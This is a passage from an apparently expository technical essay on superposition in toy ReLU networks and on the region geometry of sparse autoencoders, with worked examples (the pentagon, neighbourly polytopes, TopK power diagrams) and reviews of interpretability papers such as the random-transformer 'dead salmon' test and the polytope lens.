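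Independence matters because it makes collisions rare. If both features are active with probability q, and their values are then independent, opposed placement has an expected loss of q/3. It gives the lower loss if q < p − 3p²/4. Features that never occur together can therefore share the axis without error, even if both are common, but if they always occur together, q = p and opposed placement is never better. Correlations can also change how features are arranged, as when Prieto and colleagues obtained circles in a ReLU autoencoder with a very narrow latent space.

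The loss must also count errors on absent features. When a single feature is active in the opposed arrangement without a ReLU, its own output is correct and all the error is in the other output. If the loss scores only active features, this error doesn't count. The linear model's loss is then 2p²/3, while keeping one feature and always outputting 1/2 for the other gives a loss of p/12. Superposition therefore gives a lower loss when p is below 1/8, even without a non-linearity.

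A loss of this kind allows much denser packing. Any number of unit vectors fit in a plane, and when only one feature is active, its own output is exact. A linear model with 100 features and two latent dimensions can learn such a code even with some background activity. In one experiment, each training example had one target feature with a value up to 1, and every other feature was active with probability 0.95 at a value up to 0.1. The loss included only the target's error. After training, all 100 features had some direction, and for 31 of them, the correct output was the largest when the feature was presented alone. Without background activity, that number can easily exceed 50.

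So superposition can occur without a non-linearity under some losses. But this loss is much less demanding than the original one. In the two-feature case, it would be just as low if both features pointed the same way, even though we couldn't then tell from h which feature was present. The training procedure also selects which output to score. A later layer in a real network doesn't have this information and would receive all the false positives along with the correct value.

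The remaining premise is that the readout suppresses small or negative values. A ReLU does this for features that are never negative, as in the toy model. If x₁ could also be negative, the sign of h would no longer identify the feature, because a negative h could come from either a negative x₁ or a positive x₂.

Other non-linearities can also make superposition useful. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved this in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* for a model with no biases, features symmetric about zero, and an output function that is an odd power, such as the cube. Cubing leaves a value of 1 unchanged but reduces an interference of 0.1 to 0.001. They measured the gain, meaning how far the best weights can reduce the loss below that of a model that always outputs zero. The gain is of order pm for the linear model and for any model whose feature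 directions don't overlap. With the cube, it is of order pm³ if there are more than m³ features and p is at most about 1/m³. Superposition can therefore increase the gain by a factor on the order of 100 with ten latent dimensions (m = 10). Their upper and lower bounds don't match for less sparse features, and their proofs don't cover the ReLU.

The choice of activation function also affects which features share dimensions. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the 2022 experiments and found that the boundaries between storing and dropping a feature looked quite different with different functions.

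### The phase change with sparsity

For larger models, Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active at once. When features are very sparse, the inputs with a single active feature dominate. If that feature has the value 1, the loss summed over all choices of it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is small if the model represents many features at full strength. The second is the loss from interference. In the linear model, every non-zero dot product adds to this loss, whatever its sign. With the ReLU, a negative dot product adds nothing to it, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one.

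"Toy Models of Superposition" also compares linear and ReLU models trained with 20 features and five latent dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the rest, however sparse the features were. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store less important ones too, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important features kept dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, all the features it stored shared dimensions.

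To study the change more closely, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features on one axis and varied both p and the importance I of the second feature, with the first fixed at 1. The trained models dropped the second feature, stored both in opposition, or dropped the first, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. We can calculate one boundary from the arrangements above. Opposed placement now costs (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). The two are equal at

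p = 4I / (2 + 5I)

This gives 4/7 when I is 1, but only 0.16 when I is 0.1. If the second feature matters a tenth as much as the first, both must be active less than 16% of the time before storing them together is worthwhile.

Elhage and colleagues called this a first-order phase change because the best of the fixed arrangements changes abruptly when their losses cross. But a trained model is not restricted to those arrangements. Small adjustments to its weights and biases can lower the loss of either one, so 4/7 is only approximately where the model should switch.

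Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss of the two-feature model without biases, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He found that in part of the diagram the best weights change smoothly with sparsity. He also found an arrangement that the paper had missed. When both features are important and often active, both weights can be close to 0.71 with the same sign, so each output is the average of the two features. With equal importance, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. Keeping only one feature gives a higher loss, p/3, unless a bias supplies the mean of the other feature, which makes the two losses equal.

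### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, their arrangements differ only in the angles between feature directions. If the directions also have length 1 and the biases are zero, minimising the single-feature loss means spreading the directions over a sphere with as little overlap as possible. Elhage and colleagues compared this to the Thomson problem of finding how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves.

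"Toy Models of Superposition" reports experiments on models with 400 features and 30 latent dimensions at many levels of sparsity. For each model, it divides the number of dimensions by the approximate number of features stored. As the features became sparser, this ratio stayed near 1 over a wide range of sparsity, then near 1/2 over another. At 1/2, the features formed opposed pairs. The models probably stayed there partly because m dimensions have room for at most 2m directions with no positive dot product between any two. Opposed pairs reach that limit, and a model that stores more features has to accept some positive interference.

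The average hides differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues defined the *dimensionality* of a single feature as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The denominator measures how much all the features together occupy the direction of feature i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. For an opposed pair with length 1, the squared dot products are 1 and 1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, the squared dot products are 0.095 with each of the two neighbours and 0.655 with each of the two more distant features, which gives

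D = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1/2.5 = 2/5

In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions, so each gets 2/5 of a dimension. This fraction, the feature's dimensionality, is 2/3 for a triangle and 3/4 for a tetrahedron. In the trained models, the dimensionalities of individual features clustered around these values.

Features often formed several small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and a pair along the perpendicular axis. The triangle uses 3 × 2/3 = 2 dimensions and the pair uses 2 × 1/2 = 1. Shi and colleagues note that the features' dimensionalities can never add up to more than the number of latent dimensions. Splitting the features this way also limits the damage from collisions, because a feature interferes only with those in its own shape.

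In a pair, a triangle or a tetrahedron, all the dot products between different features are negative, so the ReLU recovers a single active feature exactly, with no bias. In a pentagon, a feature with value 1 also produces an output of 0.31 for each neighbour. Lengthening the directions to a squared length of 1.45 and adding a bias of −0.45 would remove this interference and still give an output of 1 for a feature with value 1. But a feature with value 0.5 would come out as 0.28, and any value below 0.31 would come out as zero. The slight negative bias in the trained models is a compromise between these two errors, and it also narrows the region of the plane in which each output is on.

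The pentagon arrangement depends on how often each feature occurs. Elhage and colleagues started with five features in a plane, each active 5% of the time, and varied how often one of them occurred. When it was more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed to two opposed pairs, and the model dropped the fifth feature. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so they trained each model several times and kept the best result.

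Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model, and later work supports this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of preliminary notes, corrected the 2022 paper's claim that the total number of features hardly mattered once it was much larger than the number of dimensions. In some settings, clean polygons appeared only with more features competing for the same dimensions or with longer training. The notes did not establish why features that the model eventually drops should affect the geometry. Such features might add noise even when their directions are very short, or the model might make some use of them. The geometry also depends on the objective. According to Shi and colleagues, the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues tends to put features into one large shared block where the ReLU model forms small polygons.

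### Many features in a wide layer

Polygons appear when a few features share a few dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the same ReLU model, with equally important features, at a much larger scale. Its main experiment used 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at once.

At small widths m, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features had identical statistics. The model always represented more features than it had dimensions, so it used superposition even at these widths. As m increased, it represented more features, until at a critical width it represented them all.

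Guo and colleagues explain this by the same kind of comparison as in the two-feature case. Leaving a feature out costs an amount proportional to how often it occurs, E/n, where E is the average number of active features. Including it exposes it to interference from about E other features, whose squared overlap with it averages roughly 1/m. They approximate this interference as random noise and find that including the feature costs about

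(E² / mn) · log(n/E)

up to a constant factor. The two costs are comparable when m is of the order of E log(n/E), which is therefore how the critical width grows. Doubling E from 50 to 100 raises it by a factor of about 1.7. The derivation is an approximation for large numbers of features, not an exact result, but the trained models followed the predicted scaling. It also matches the number of measurements that compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals, needs to recover a signal with E non-zero entries out of n.

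Below this transition, the loss comes mostly from features that the model leaves out, so it falls slowly as the layer widens. Well above it, every feature has a direction, and widening the layer shrinks the overlaps, so the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the model represented the frequent ones first. It then needed a larger width to represent every feature, but its loss was lower because the features it left out were rare.

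## Which sets of active features a region can name

Even if every feature has a direction, we may not be able to tell from an activation which features are active, because some combinations of features cancel out or resemble other combinations. With ReLU readouts, we can ask whether the activation space has a region where exactly the readouts for a given set of features are on, and whether the activation lies in that region when those features are active.

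### Neurons, readouts and latents

Three lists of what is on for a given input are easy to confuse. A *neuron pattern* lists which of a layer's own ReLU units are on. A *readout pattern* lists which feature readouts are on, where a readout is a ReLU unit designed to be on when one specific feature is active, like an output of the toy model. A *latent pattern* lists which latents are on in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Researchers intend each readout or latent to stand for one feature, but a neuron need not.

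For example, suppose a layer has three neurons with outputs a, b and c. Feature p adds its value to a and b, feature q to b and c, and feature r to a and c. If only p is active, a and b are on. If two or more features are active, every neuron is on. The eight possible sets of active features therefore produce only five neuron patterns.

The sizes of the outputs still separate the sets. If p and q are both 1, the layer outputs (1, 2, 1), but if p and r are both 1, it outputs (2, 1, 1). The readout ReLU((a + b − c)/2) always equals the value of p, and similar readouts work for q and r, so the pattern of active readouts distinguishes all eight sets.

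Readouts depend on the feature directions, which are usually unknown in a trained network. An SAE tries to find them from the activations.

### The regions of the pentagon

Let w₁ to w₅ be the pentagon's unit feature directions, numbered in order around the circle. Each feature has the readout ReLU(wᵢ·h − 0.309). Since neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.309, a single active feature with a value of at most 1 turns on no other readout.

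The five boundary lines enclose a pentagon and extend to form a five-pointed star, cutting the plane into 16 regions. No readout is on inside the pentagon, and one is on in each point of the star. Two neighbouring readouts are on in each region between adjacent points, and three consecutive readouts are on in the region beyond each tip. The tips are at w₁ to w₅, so a feature that is active alone with a value between 0.309 and 1 lies in its own point of the star.

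There are 32 possible sets of active features. The table shows what happens when every active feature has the value 1. Each row gives one example, and rotating it gives the other sets of the same kind.

| Active features | Sets of this kind | Readouts that are on, with their values |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | none |
| 1 | 5 | 1 (0.69) |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 1 (1.00), 2 (1.00) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 1 (0.19), 2 (1.31), 3 (0.19) |
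| 1, 3 | 5 | 2 (0.31) |
| 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 1 (0.19), 2 (0.19) |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 2 (0.50), 3 (0.50) |
| all five | 1 | none |

The first four rows cover 16 sets, and for each the right readouts are on, though some values are wrong. The other 16 sets have no region of their own. When features 1 and 3 are active, for example, the activation is w₁ + w₃ = 0.618w₂. Only the readout for feature 2 is on, although feature 2 is absent. Feature 2 alone with the value 0.618 would produce the same activation, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

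No region has the pattern {1, 3}, however large features 1 and 3 are. For any activation h, w₁·h + w₃·h equals 0.618(w₂·h). If w₁·h and w₃·h are both above 0.309, then w₂·h is above 1, so the readout for feature 2 is also on.

If all the readouts have the same positive threshold t, a set of features has a region exactly when a hyperplane can separate the tips of its directions from the origin and from all the other tips. This is because, for a given h, the points x with x·h = t form a hyperplane with the origin on one side, and readout i is on when the tip of wᵢ is on the other side. For example, a line can separate w₁, w₂ and w₃ in this way, but not w₁ and w₃ without w₂.

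Using different thresholds can create a region for {1, 3}. For example, if we raise the threshold for feature 2 to 1.2, only readouts 1 and 3 are on at h = 1.1w₂. But feature 2 then has no region of its own, because whenever w₂·h exceeds 1.2, w₁·h and w₃·h add up to more than 0.74, so at least one of them exceeds its threshold of 0.309.

When features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the activation lies outside the new region, which was meant to contain it. The activation is still 0.618w₂, where no readout is now on, and both features would need values above 1.62 to reach the new region. So a set can have a region that does not contain its activations.

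### How many sets can have a region

According to the region-count formula, n readouts on an m-dimensional space have at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)

patterns, out of 2ⁿ sets. The pentagon reaches this limit, with 16 out of 32. With 100 features in ten dimensions, at most about 2 × 10¹³ sets can have a region, out of about 10³⁰.

This sum is also the number of sets with at most m features, but those sets don't always each get a region. The pentagon has 16 regions and 16 sets of at most two features. However, five of the regions belong to sets of three, so five pairs have no region. If every set of at most m features had a region, only larger sets would be left out, and those rarely occur if features are sparse.

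Whatever the directions and thresholds, once there are m + 2 features, at least one set of m/2 + 1 features or fewer has no region. To see why, let zᵢ be the value of readout i before the ReLU, which is an affine function of h. Any m + 2 affine functions on an m-dimensional space satisfy some linear relation, and moving its negative terms to the other side gives an equation between two sums with positive coefficients. The zᵢ on one side can't all be positive while those on the other side are all zero or less, so the set of features on the smaller side has no region. That side has at most m/2 + 1 features. In the plane, this means a set of at most two features, such as {1, 3} with equal thresholds or {2} with the raised threshold.

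Feature directions can be chosen so that every set of up to m/2 features (rounded down) has a region, however many features there are. The tips of these directions are the corners of a *neighbourly polytope*. A polytope is a solid with flat faces, and it is k-neighbourly if any k of its corners are the corners of a face. If a hyperplane touches the polytope only along that face, moving it slightly inwards cuts off exactly those k corners. If the origin is inside the polytope, it stays on the other side of the hyperplane, so the set passes the geometric test.

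A pentagon is only 1-neighbourly, because corners 1 and 3 don't share a side. In four dimensions, any number of features can form a 2-neighbourly polytope. One way is to give each feature an angle θ and the direction

w(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)/√2

To find a region for the features at angles α and β, consider the product

(1 − cos(θ − α))(1 − cos(θ − β))

The product is zero at α and β and positive at every other angle. Multiplying it out gives a positive constant minus w(θ)·h, where the vector h depends only on α and β. So w(θ)·h is largest at exactly those two angles, and we can rescale h so that only the readouts at α and β exceed their threshold. With 100 equally spaced angles, all 4,950 pairs have a region. With m/2 frequencies instead of two, the same construction works for sets of up to m/2 features in m dimensions.

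By this standard, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can have a separate region for every set of up to 2,048 features. The number of available regions is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on a wide layer.

### Whether the activation lands in the right region

The harder requirement is that the activation lie in the region of the features that produced it, and the 100 features in four dimensions don't meet it. If the features at 0° and 90° are both active with value 1, each has a dot product of 0.5 with the activation, so the thresholds must be below 0.5 for both readouts to be on. But if the feature at 0° is active alone, the feature at 3.6° has a dot product of 0.995 with the activation, so its readout is on too. No common threshold gives the right pattern in both cases.

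It's easier to land in the right region if the feature directions overlap little. Suppose they have length 1, no two have a dot product larger than μ in absolute value, and k features are active with value 1. The dot product of the activation with an active feature's direction is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, and with an inactive one's it is at most kμ. A threshold fits between these two values if

(2k − 1)μ < 1

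With μ = 0.1, any set of up to five features therefore lands in the right region. If active features can have any value between 0.5 and 1, the same argument guarantees this only for sets of up to two. These are worst-case limits, and in practice larger sets often land in the right region because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

A slower decoder can recover more than a single layer of ReLU readouts can. It searches for the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the activation exactly. According to Levine, this search exactly recovers every combination of up to s active features if the feature directions preserve the squared length of every combination of up to 2s features to within a factor of 1 ± δ, where δ is less than 1/√2.

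Neighbourliness determines when the search works. *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* states a theorem by Donoho for features that can be positive or negative. The polytope in the theorem has two corners for each feature, one at the tip of the feature's direction and one at the opposite point. The search recovers every combination of up to k features if and only if any k corners that include no opposite pair are the corners of a face. A similar result holds for features that are never negative. With that restriction, the search recovers every pair in the four-dimensional example, although the ReLU readouts do not. It still fails for features 1 and 3 of the pentagon. Their values add up to 2, but feature 2 produces the same activation with a value of 0.618, so the search returns feature 2.

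### Sparse autoencoders

Both kinds of decoder need to know the feature directions. An SAE has to learn them. It takes an activation x with n coordinates and computes d latents, where d is usually larger than n:

z = ρ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most latents at zero. The columns of W_dec are called the *dictionary*, and the SAE rebuilds x by adding up a few of them. If vᵢ is the weighted sum for latent i, including its bias, the three most common designs differ in when they keep it:

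| Design | Latent i equals vᵢ if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | vᵢ is positive | 0 |
| JumpReLU | vᵢ exceeds a threshold τ | 0 |
| TopK | vᵢ is among the K largest sums | 0 |

ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs need a penalty during training to keep the number of active latents low, whereas a TopK SAE fixes the number in advance.

An SAE divides activation space into regions just as a ReLU layer does. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, write S for the set of latents that are on and P_S for the diagonal matrix that keeps those latents and sets the rest to zero. On the region where S stays the same, the SAE computes

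x̂ = W_dec P_S(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

which is an affine map. The reconstruction can vary in at most as many directions as there are latents in S. The conditions for a region are linear inequalities, vᵢ > τ for latents that are on and vᵢ < τ for the rest, or in a TopK SAE vᵢ > vⱼ whenever latent i is on and latent j is off. The regions are therefore convex. Only the ReLU design is continuous across their boundaries in general. A JumpReLU latent, for example, jumps from 0 to τ as soon as it switches on.

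Budd and colleagues say that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have 2ᵈ regions, where d is the number of latents. That is the number of conceivable sets of active latents, but an SAE with more latents than input dimensions has fewer regions. In one of their experiments, the activations had 2,304 dimensions and the SAE had 4,096 latents, so by the region-count formula, some of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ sets have no region, whatever the SAE learns.

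### The regions of a TopK SAE

The main theorem that Budd and colleagues prove about this geometry describes the regions of a TopK SAE as a *power diagram*. A power diagram has a list of centres μᵢ, each with a weight αᵢ, and assigns a point x to the centre with the smallest value of

‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ

If all the weights are equal, every point belongs to its nearest centre, and the result is a Voronoi diagram. Raising a centre's weight enlarges its cell. In a *Kth-order* power diagram, each cell belongs to a set of K centres and contains the points for which those centres have the K smallest values.

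Budd and colleagues show that the regions of a TopK SAE with d latents form a Kth-order power diagram with C(d, K) cells, and that every such diagram comes from some TopK encoder. The centres and weights are

μᵢ = row i of W_enc and αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖μᵢ‖²

where bᵢ is the encoder bias of latent i. Substituting them into the definition and multiplying out the square gives

‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(μᵢ·x + bᵢ) = ‖x‖² − 2vᵢ

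Since ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, the K largest sums vᵢ belong to the K centres with the smallest values.

These regions also form an ordinary power diagram with one centre for each set S of K latents. The centre is the average of the K encoder rows, and its weight is

β_S = ‖(1/K) Σ μᵢ‖² + (2/K) Σ bᵢ

with both sums running over the latents in S. Not every power diagram with C(d, K) cells can arise in this way, because the centres have to be averages of the same d vectors. Budd and colleagues claim that the corners of a regular hexagon cannot be the six pairwise averages of four points. In fact they can. The four points are the hexagon's centre and three alternate corners moved twice as far out. But their general statement is still correct. The six pairwise averages of four points always form three pairs with a common midpoint, and most sets of six centres do not.

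Some cells can be empty. Suppose an SAE for the pentagon has w₁ to w₅ as its encoder rows, no biases, and K = 2. An input's two largest dot products with these rows always belong to neighbouring directions, so only five of the ten cells contain any points, and each of the five is the wedge between two neighbouring directions. The centre for {1, 3} is 0.309w₂, which lies inside the pentagon formed by the centres of the neighbouring pairs, so its cell is empty.

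This SAE also turns on two latents when only one feature is active. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, latents 2 and 5 tie for the second-largest value at 0.309, so a slight disturbance to the activation determines which of them is on. The ReLU readouts with threshold 0.309 do not have this problem, because the number of active readouts can vary.

### Comparison with k-means and local PCA

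In k-means clustering, one chooses k centres so that the points of a data set are as close as possible to their nearest centre. This divides space into cells, one for each centre, and replacing every point by the centre of its cell gives an autoencoder. Budd and colleagues point out that an SAE generalises this by computing an affine map on each region instead of a constant.

They then work out the most accurate affine map for each region if the maps don't have to share anything. On region i, it is

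G(x) = x̄ᵢ + Σ (ξ·(x − x̄ᵢ)) ξ

where x̄ᵢ is the average of the data in the region and the sum runs over the directions ξ, of length 1, along which that data varies most. This is PCA applied separately to each region. If each active code entry costs λ, the autoencoder should keep the directions along which the variance exceeds λ, so regions where the data is higher-dimensional get more entries.

This general autoencoder is at least as accurate as an SAE with the same regions and the same number of active entries in each, because it can use the best directions for each region. But its code is hard to interpret, because the third entry in one region is unrelated to the third entry in another. An SAE uses the same dictionary everywhere, with a subset of it active in each region, so a latent can have the same meaning across many regions.

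Budd and colleagues compared the methods on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. The TopK SAE's error was consistently lower than that of k-means and higher than that of k-means with one PCA direction per cluster. This agrees with the theory, but the demonstration is small.

*Deep Autoencoders* (Cosentino, Balestriero and colleagues, 2020) proves a condition for an autoencoder without biases to reconstruct the data in a region exactly. Each encoder vector must have a dot product of 1 with its own decoder vector and 0 with the other decoder vectors in use. In the pentagon, the encoder vector for feature 1 must therefore be perpendicular to w₂ when features 1 and 2 are active, and to w₅ when features 1 and 5 are active. No nonzero vector in the plane is perpendicular to both. A deep autoencoder can use different encoder vectors in different regions, but an SAE has only one for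 each latent, so some of its feature values will be wrong.

The encoder alone determines the regions. With the encoder fixed, finding the best decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem. Budd and colleagues used this to train SAEs by alternating between gradient descent on the encoder and solving for the decoder exactly. For ReLU latents, the method gave lower error on new data than standard training, especially when training data was scarce. For TopK latents on language-model activations, it was unstable at small K and slightly to substantially worse than standard training at larger K.

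### The geometry that each design assumes

The encoder determines the regions, so its design limits which features an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies this through each latent's *receptive field*, the set of activations for which the latent is on. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, the receptive field is a half-space, so a latent can match a concept exactly only if a hyperplane separates activations with the concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, the receptive field is a union of pyramid-shaped cells, such as the two wedges on either side of w₁ in the pentagon. This suits concepts that differ in direction. Fixing K also builds in the assumption that every concept needs the same number of latents.

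They tested these assumptions on artificial data. In one experiment, they placed clusters of points in a plane at different distances from the origin, so that a line could separate each outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. They scored the best latents for each cluster by F1, which combines recall (the fraction of the cluster's points that activate the latent) and precision (the fraction of the points activating the latent that belong to the cluster). The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored a perfect 1 for an outer cluster. For an inner cluster, they never exceeded 0.5, because every half-space that contained it also contained points from other clusters.

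Another experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE could account for 80% of a cluster's variance only if K exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster varied in. The other designs adapted the number of active latents to the cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE that makes neither assumption. It compares an activation with a list of points cᵢ, called prototypes, and computes

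z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − cᵢ‖²)

where λ is a scaling factor. Sparsemax finds the list of non-negative numbers with sum 1 that is closest to its input, and usually sets many of them to zero. A latent is on only near its own prototype, so its receptive field can surround a cluster instead of extending to infinity. Like the other designs, SpaDE is affine wherever the set of active latents stays the same. Its best latents had an F1 of 1 for both the inner and the outer cluster.

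On activations from small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly, while those of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower. On an image model's activations for ten classes of photographs, SpaDE scored highest for every class but was perfect for only a few.

Hindupur and colleagues considered only concepts that exclude each other, as when a word is either a noun or a verb, so their experiments don't test how well an SAE identifies sets of features. They note that SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates the concepts, and that it may split one concept into several special cases.

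In SpaDE the latents sum to 1, which also changes what an active latent means. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. If concepts are directions, the reconstruction can be any sum of dictionary vectors with non-negative coefficients, so a latent can grow without limit. If they are points, the reconstruction is a weighted average of a few of them, so the active latents locate the activation among nearby examples and don't necessarily mean that several separate features are present.

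### Whether the latents are the network's own features

Any SAE divides activation space into regions, whether or not its latents correspond to anything in the network. Levine asks whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that merely make the activations easier to describe. Theorems that guarantee recovery of the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its vectors, require features that are exactly sparse and occur in sufficiently varied combinations, but in real networks some features tend to occur together.

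In the pentagon, for example, suppose features 1 and 2 are always active together with value 1, and an SAE with unit-length dictionary vectors has a penalty equal to the sum of its latents. Using one latent for each feature gives a penalty of 2, while a single latent in the direction of w₁ + w₂ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.62. Training will therefore favour the merged latent, whose receptive field will stand for the pair. Merging them loses nothing as long as the features never occur separately, but another part of the network may still use them separately.

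In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether the usual measures of SAE quality depend on what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new weights drawn at random with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. As a control, they also ran the trained models with each token (a word or word fragment) given a new random vector each time it appeared.

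To produce a score for each latent, a language model first described what turned the latent on, using examples of text. The model was then given text with some tokens marked and judged from the description which marks were correct. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, and the control's scores were close to chance. Measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar for trained and random weights. The scores differed more for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to tell trained from random one-layer transformers.

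Budd and colleagues call this a "dead salmon" experiment, after a 2009 brain-imaging study of a dead fish used to argue for stricter statistics. This experiment shows that a latent can have a clear description even if the network has learned nothing. One likely reason is that language is sparse. A random network still produces similar activations for a given token, unless the context changes them too much. If a latent is on only for those activations, a description as simple as "the word 'river'" will score well.

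However, the result doesn't show that latents from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that some of these latents clearly reflect learned computation, and that an SAE on a random network may accurately describe the little that the network does. Their paper's original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the current title limits the claim to the metrics. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, whose SAEs on models of chess games found considerably more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. They suggest that chess may differ from language because useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily rare.

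Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, while latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. A latent that responds to many different tokens with a common meaning is therefore better evidence of a learned feature than a high description score, though the spread alone does not show that the tokens share a meaning.

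## Regions or directions as the units of explanation

The units in a ReLU network's later layers already divide its activation space into regions, and an SAE adds others. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that groups of the network's own regions may explain it better than directions do. They call an activation region a polytope and an activation pattern a spline code. Their patterns cover a chosen run of layers, such as from a middle layer to the output, so the regions lie in the activation space at the start of that run.

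### The argument for regions

Without its ReLUs, a network would compute only an affine map, which cannot make two classes linearly separable if they aren't already, or remove the interference between overlapping features. ReLUs can do both, so by this argument an explanation that mentions only directions leaves out much of the computation.

The next premise is that the meaning of a direction can depend on the activation's length. In the pentagon with thresholds of 0.309, an activation along w₁ turns on no readout at length 0.2, only readout 1 at length 0.6, and readouts 1, 2 and 5 at length 2. Black and colleagues saw a similar effect in InceptionV1, an image classifier. When they scaled up a hidden activation from a picture of a cougar, the network's classification changed to cheetah. A direction may therefore have a fixed meaning only over some range of lengths, and the linear representation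 hypothesis doesn't define that range.

Inside a single activation region, a step along a given direction always has the same effect on the output, because the network applies one affine map there. A neighbouring region's activation pattern differs in only one unit, so its map should be similar unless that unit has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues therefore expect the *Hamming distance* between two patterns, the number of units whose state differs, to roughly track the difference between their maps. They conclude that a feature may be a group of nearby regions with similar maps. This modifies the directions view but doesn't replace it, because directions still have a stable meaning inside such a group.

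We can expect regions a small Hamming distance apart to have similar maps, but they may not, because one unit with large weights can matter more than hundreds with small ones. Scaling an activation can also change the prediction without moving the activation across a boundary. Suppose a region's map gives one class the score 2s and another the score s + 0.5, where s is the scale of the activation. The second class scores higher when s is below 0.5 and the first scores higher when s is above 0.5, even though every unit stays in the same state. Scaling within a region is certain to preserve the ranking of the classes only if the region's map has no constant term.

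### Grouping activation patterns

If small regions have one meaning each, clusters of nearby activations should too. Black and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 and on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with a standard clustering algorithm. In GPT-2, they clustered activations from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are the fully connected layers of a transformer. They read the examples in each cluster, and most clusters seemed to have a single meaning, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state.

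They then discarded the sizes of the activations and clustered only the patterns, using the Hamming distance. Many of these clusters also made sense. In early layers, one contained "http" and "https". In later layers, one contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials, and another contained references to figures and tables. Black and colleagues' labels for the clusters are judgements, though, and one includes a question mark.

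A pattern retains much of an activation's meaning even without magnitudes. The proposed explanation is that a pattern is a list of linear inequalities, which together confine the activation to a small part of the space.

This does not show that directions do worse. To compare the two, Black and colleagues took activations from layer 4 of GPT-2 small and found 64 directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation as a sum of directions with non-negative weights. They checked which clusters of patterns contained the activations best aligned with each direction. If directions generally had several meanings, a single direction should have picked out unrelated clusters. The directions were largely monosemantic (they had one meaning each), and the same was true in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues plotted only the best-aligned activations, so they could have missed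 a second meaning at lower alignment. Even so, their evidence for units with several meanings comes mainly from single neurons, which the directions view doesn't treat as basic either.

It is also not very surprising that nearby activations have similar meanings, since a network that treats similar inputs alike will often map them close together. SAE experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may do this too. A stricter test would start with a direction that has several meanings and check whether each meaning occupies its own group of regions along that direction.

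### Boundaries within and between classes

Black and colleagues also predicted that a trained network would have more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Activations from different classes are usually further apart, so a straight line between them would cross more boundaries even if the boundaries were spread evenly. To correct for this, they divided the Hamming distance between two patterns by the ordinary distance between the activations.

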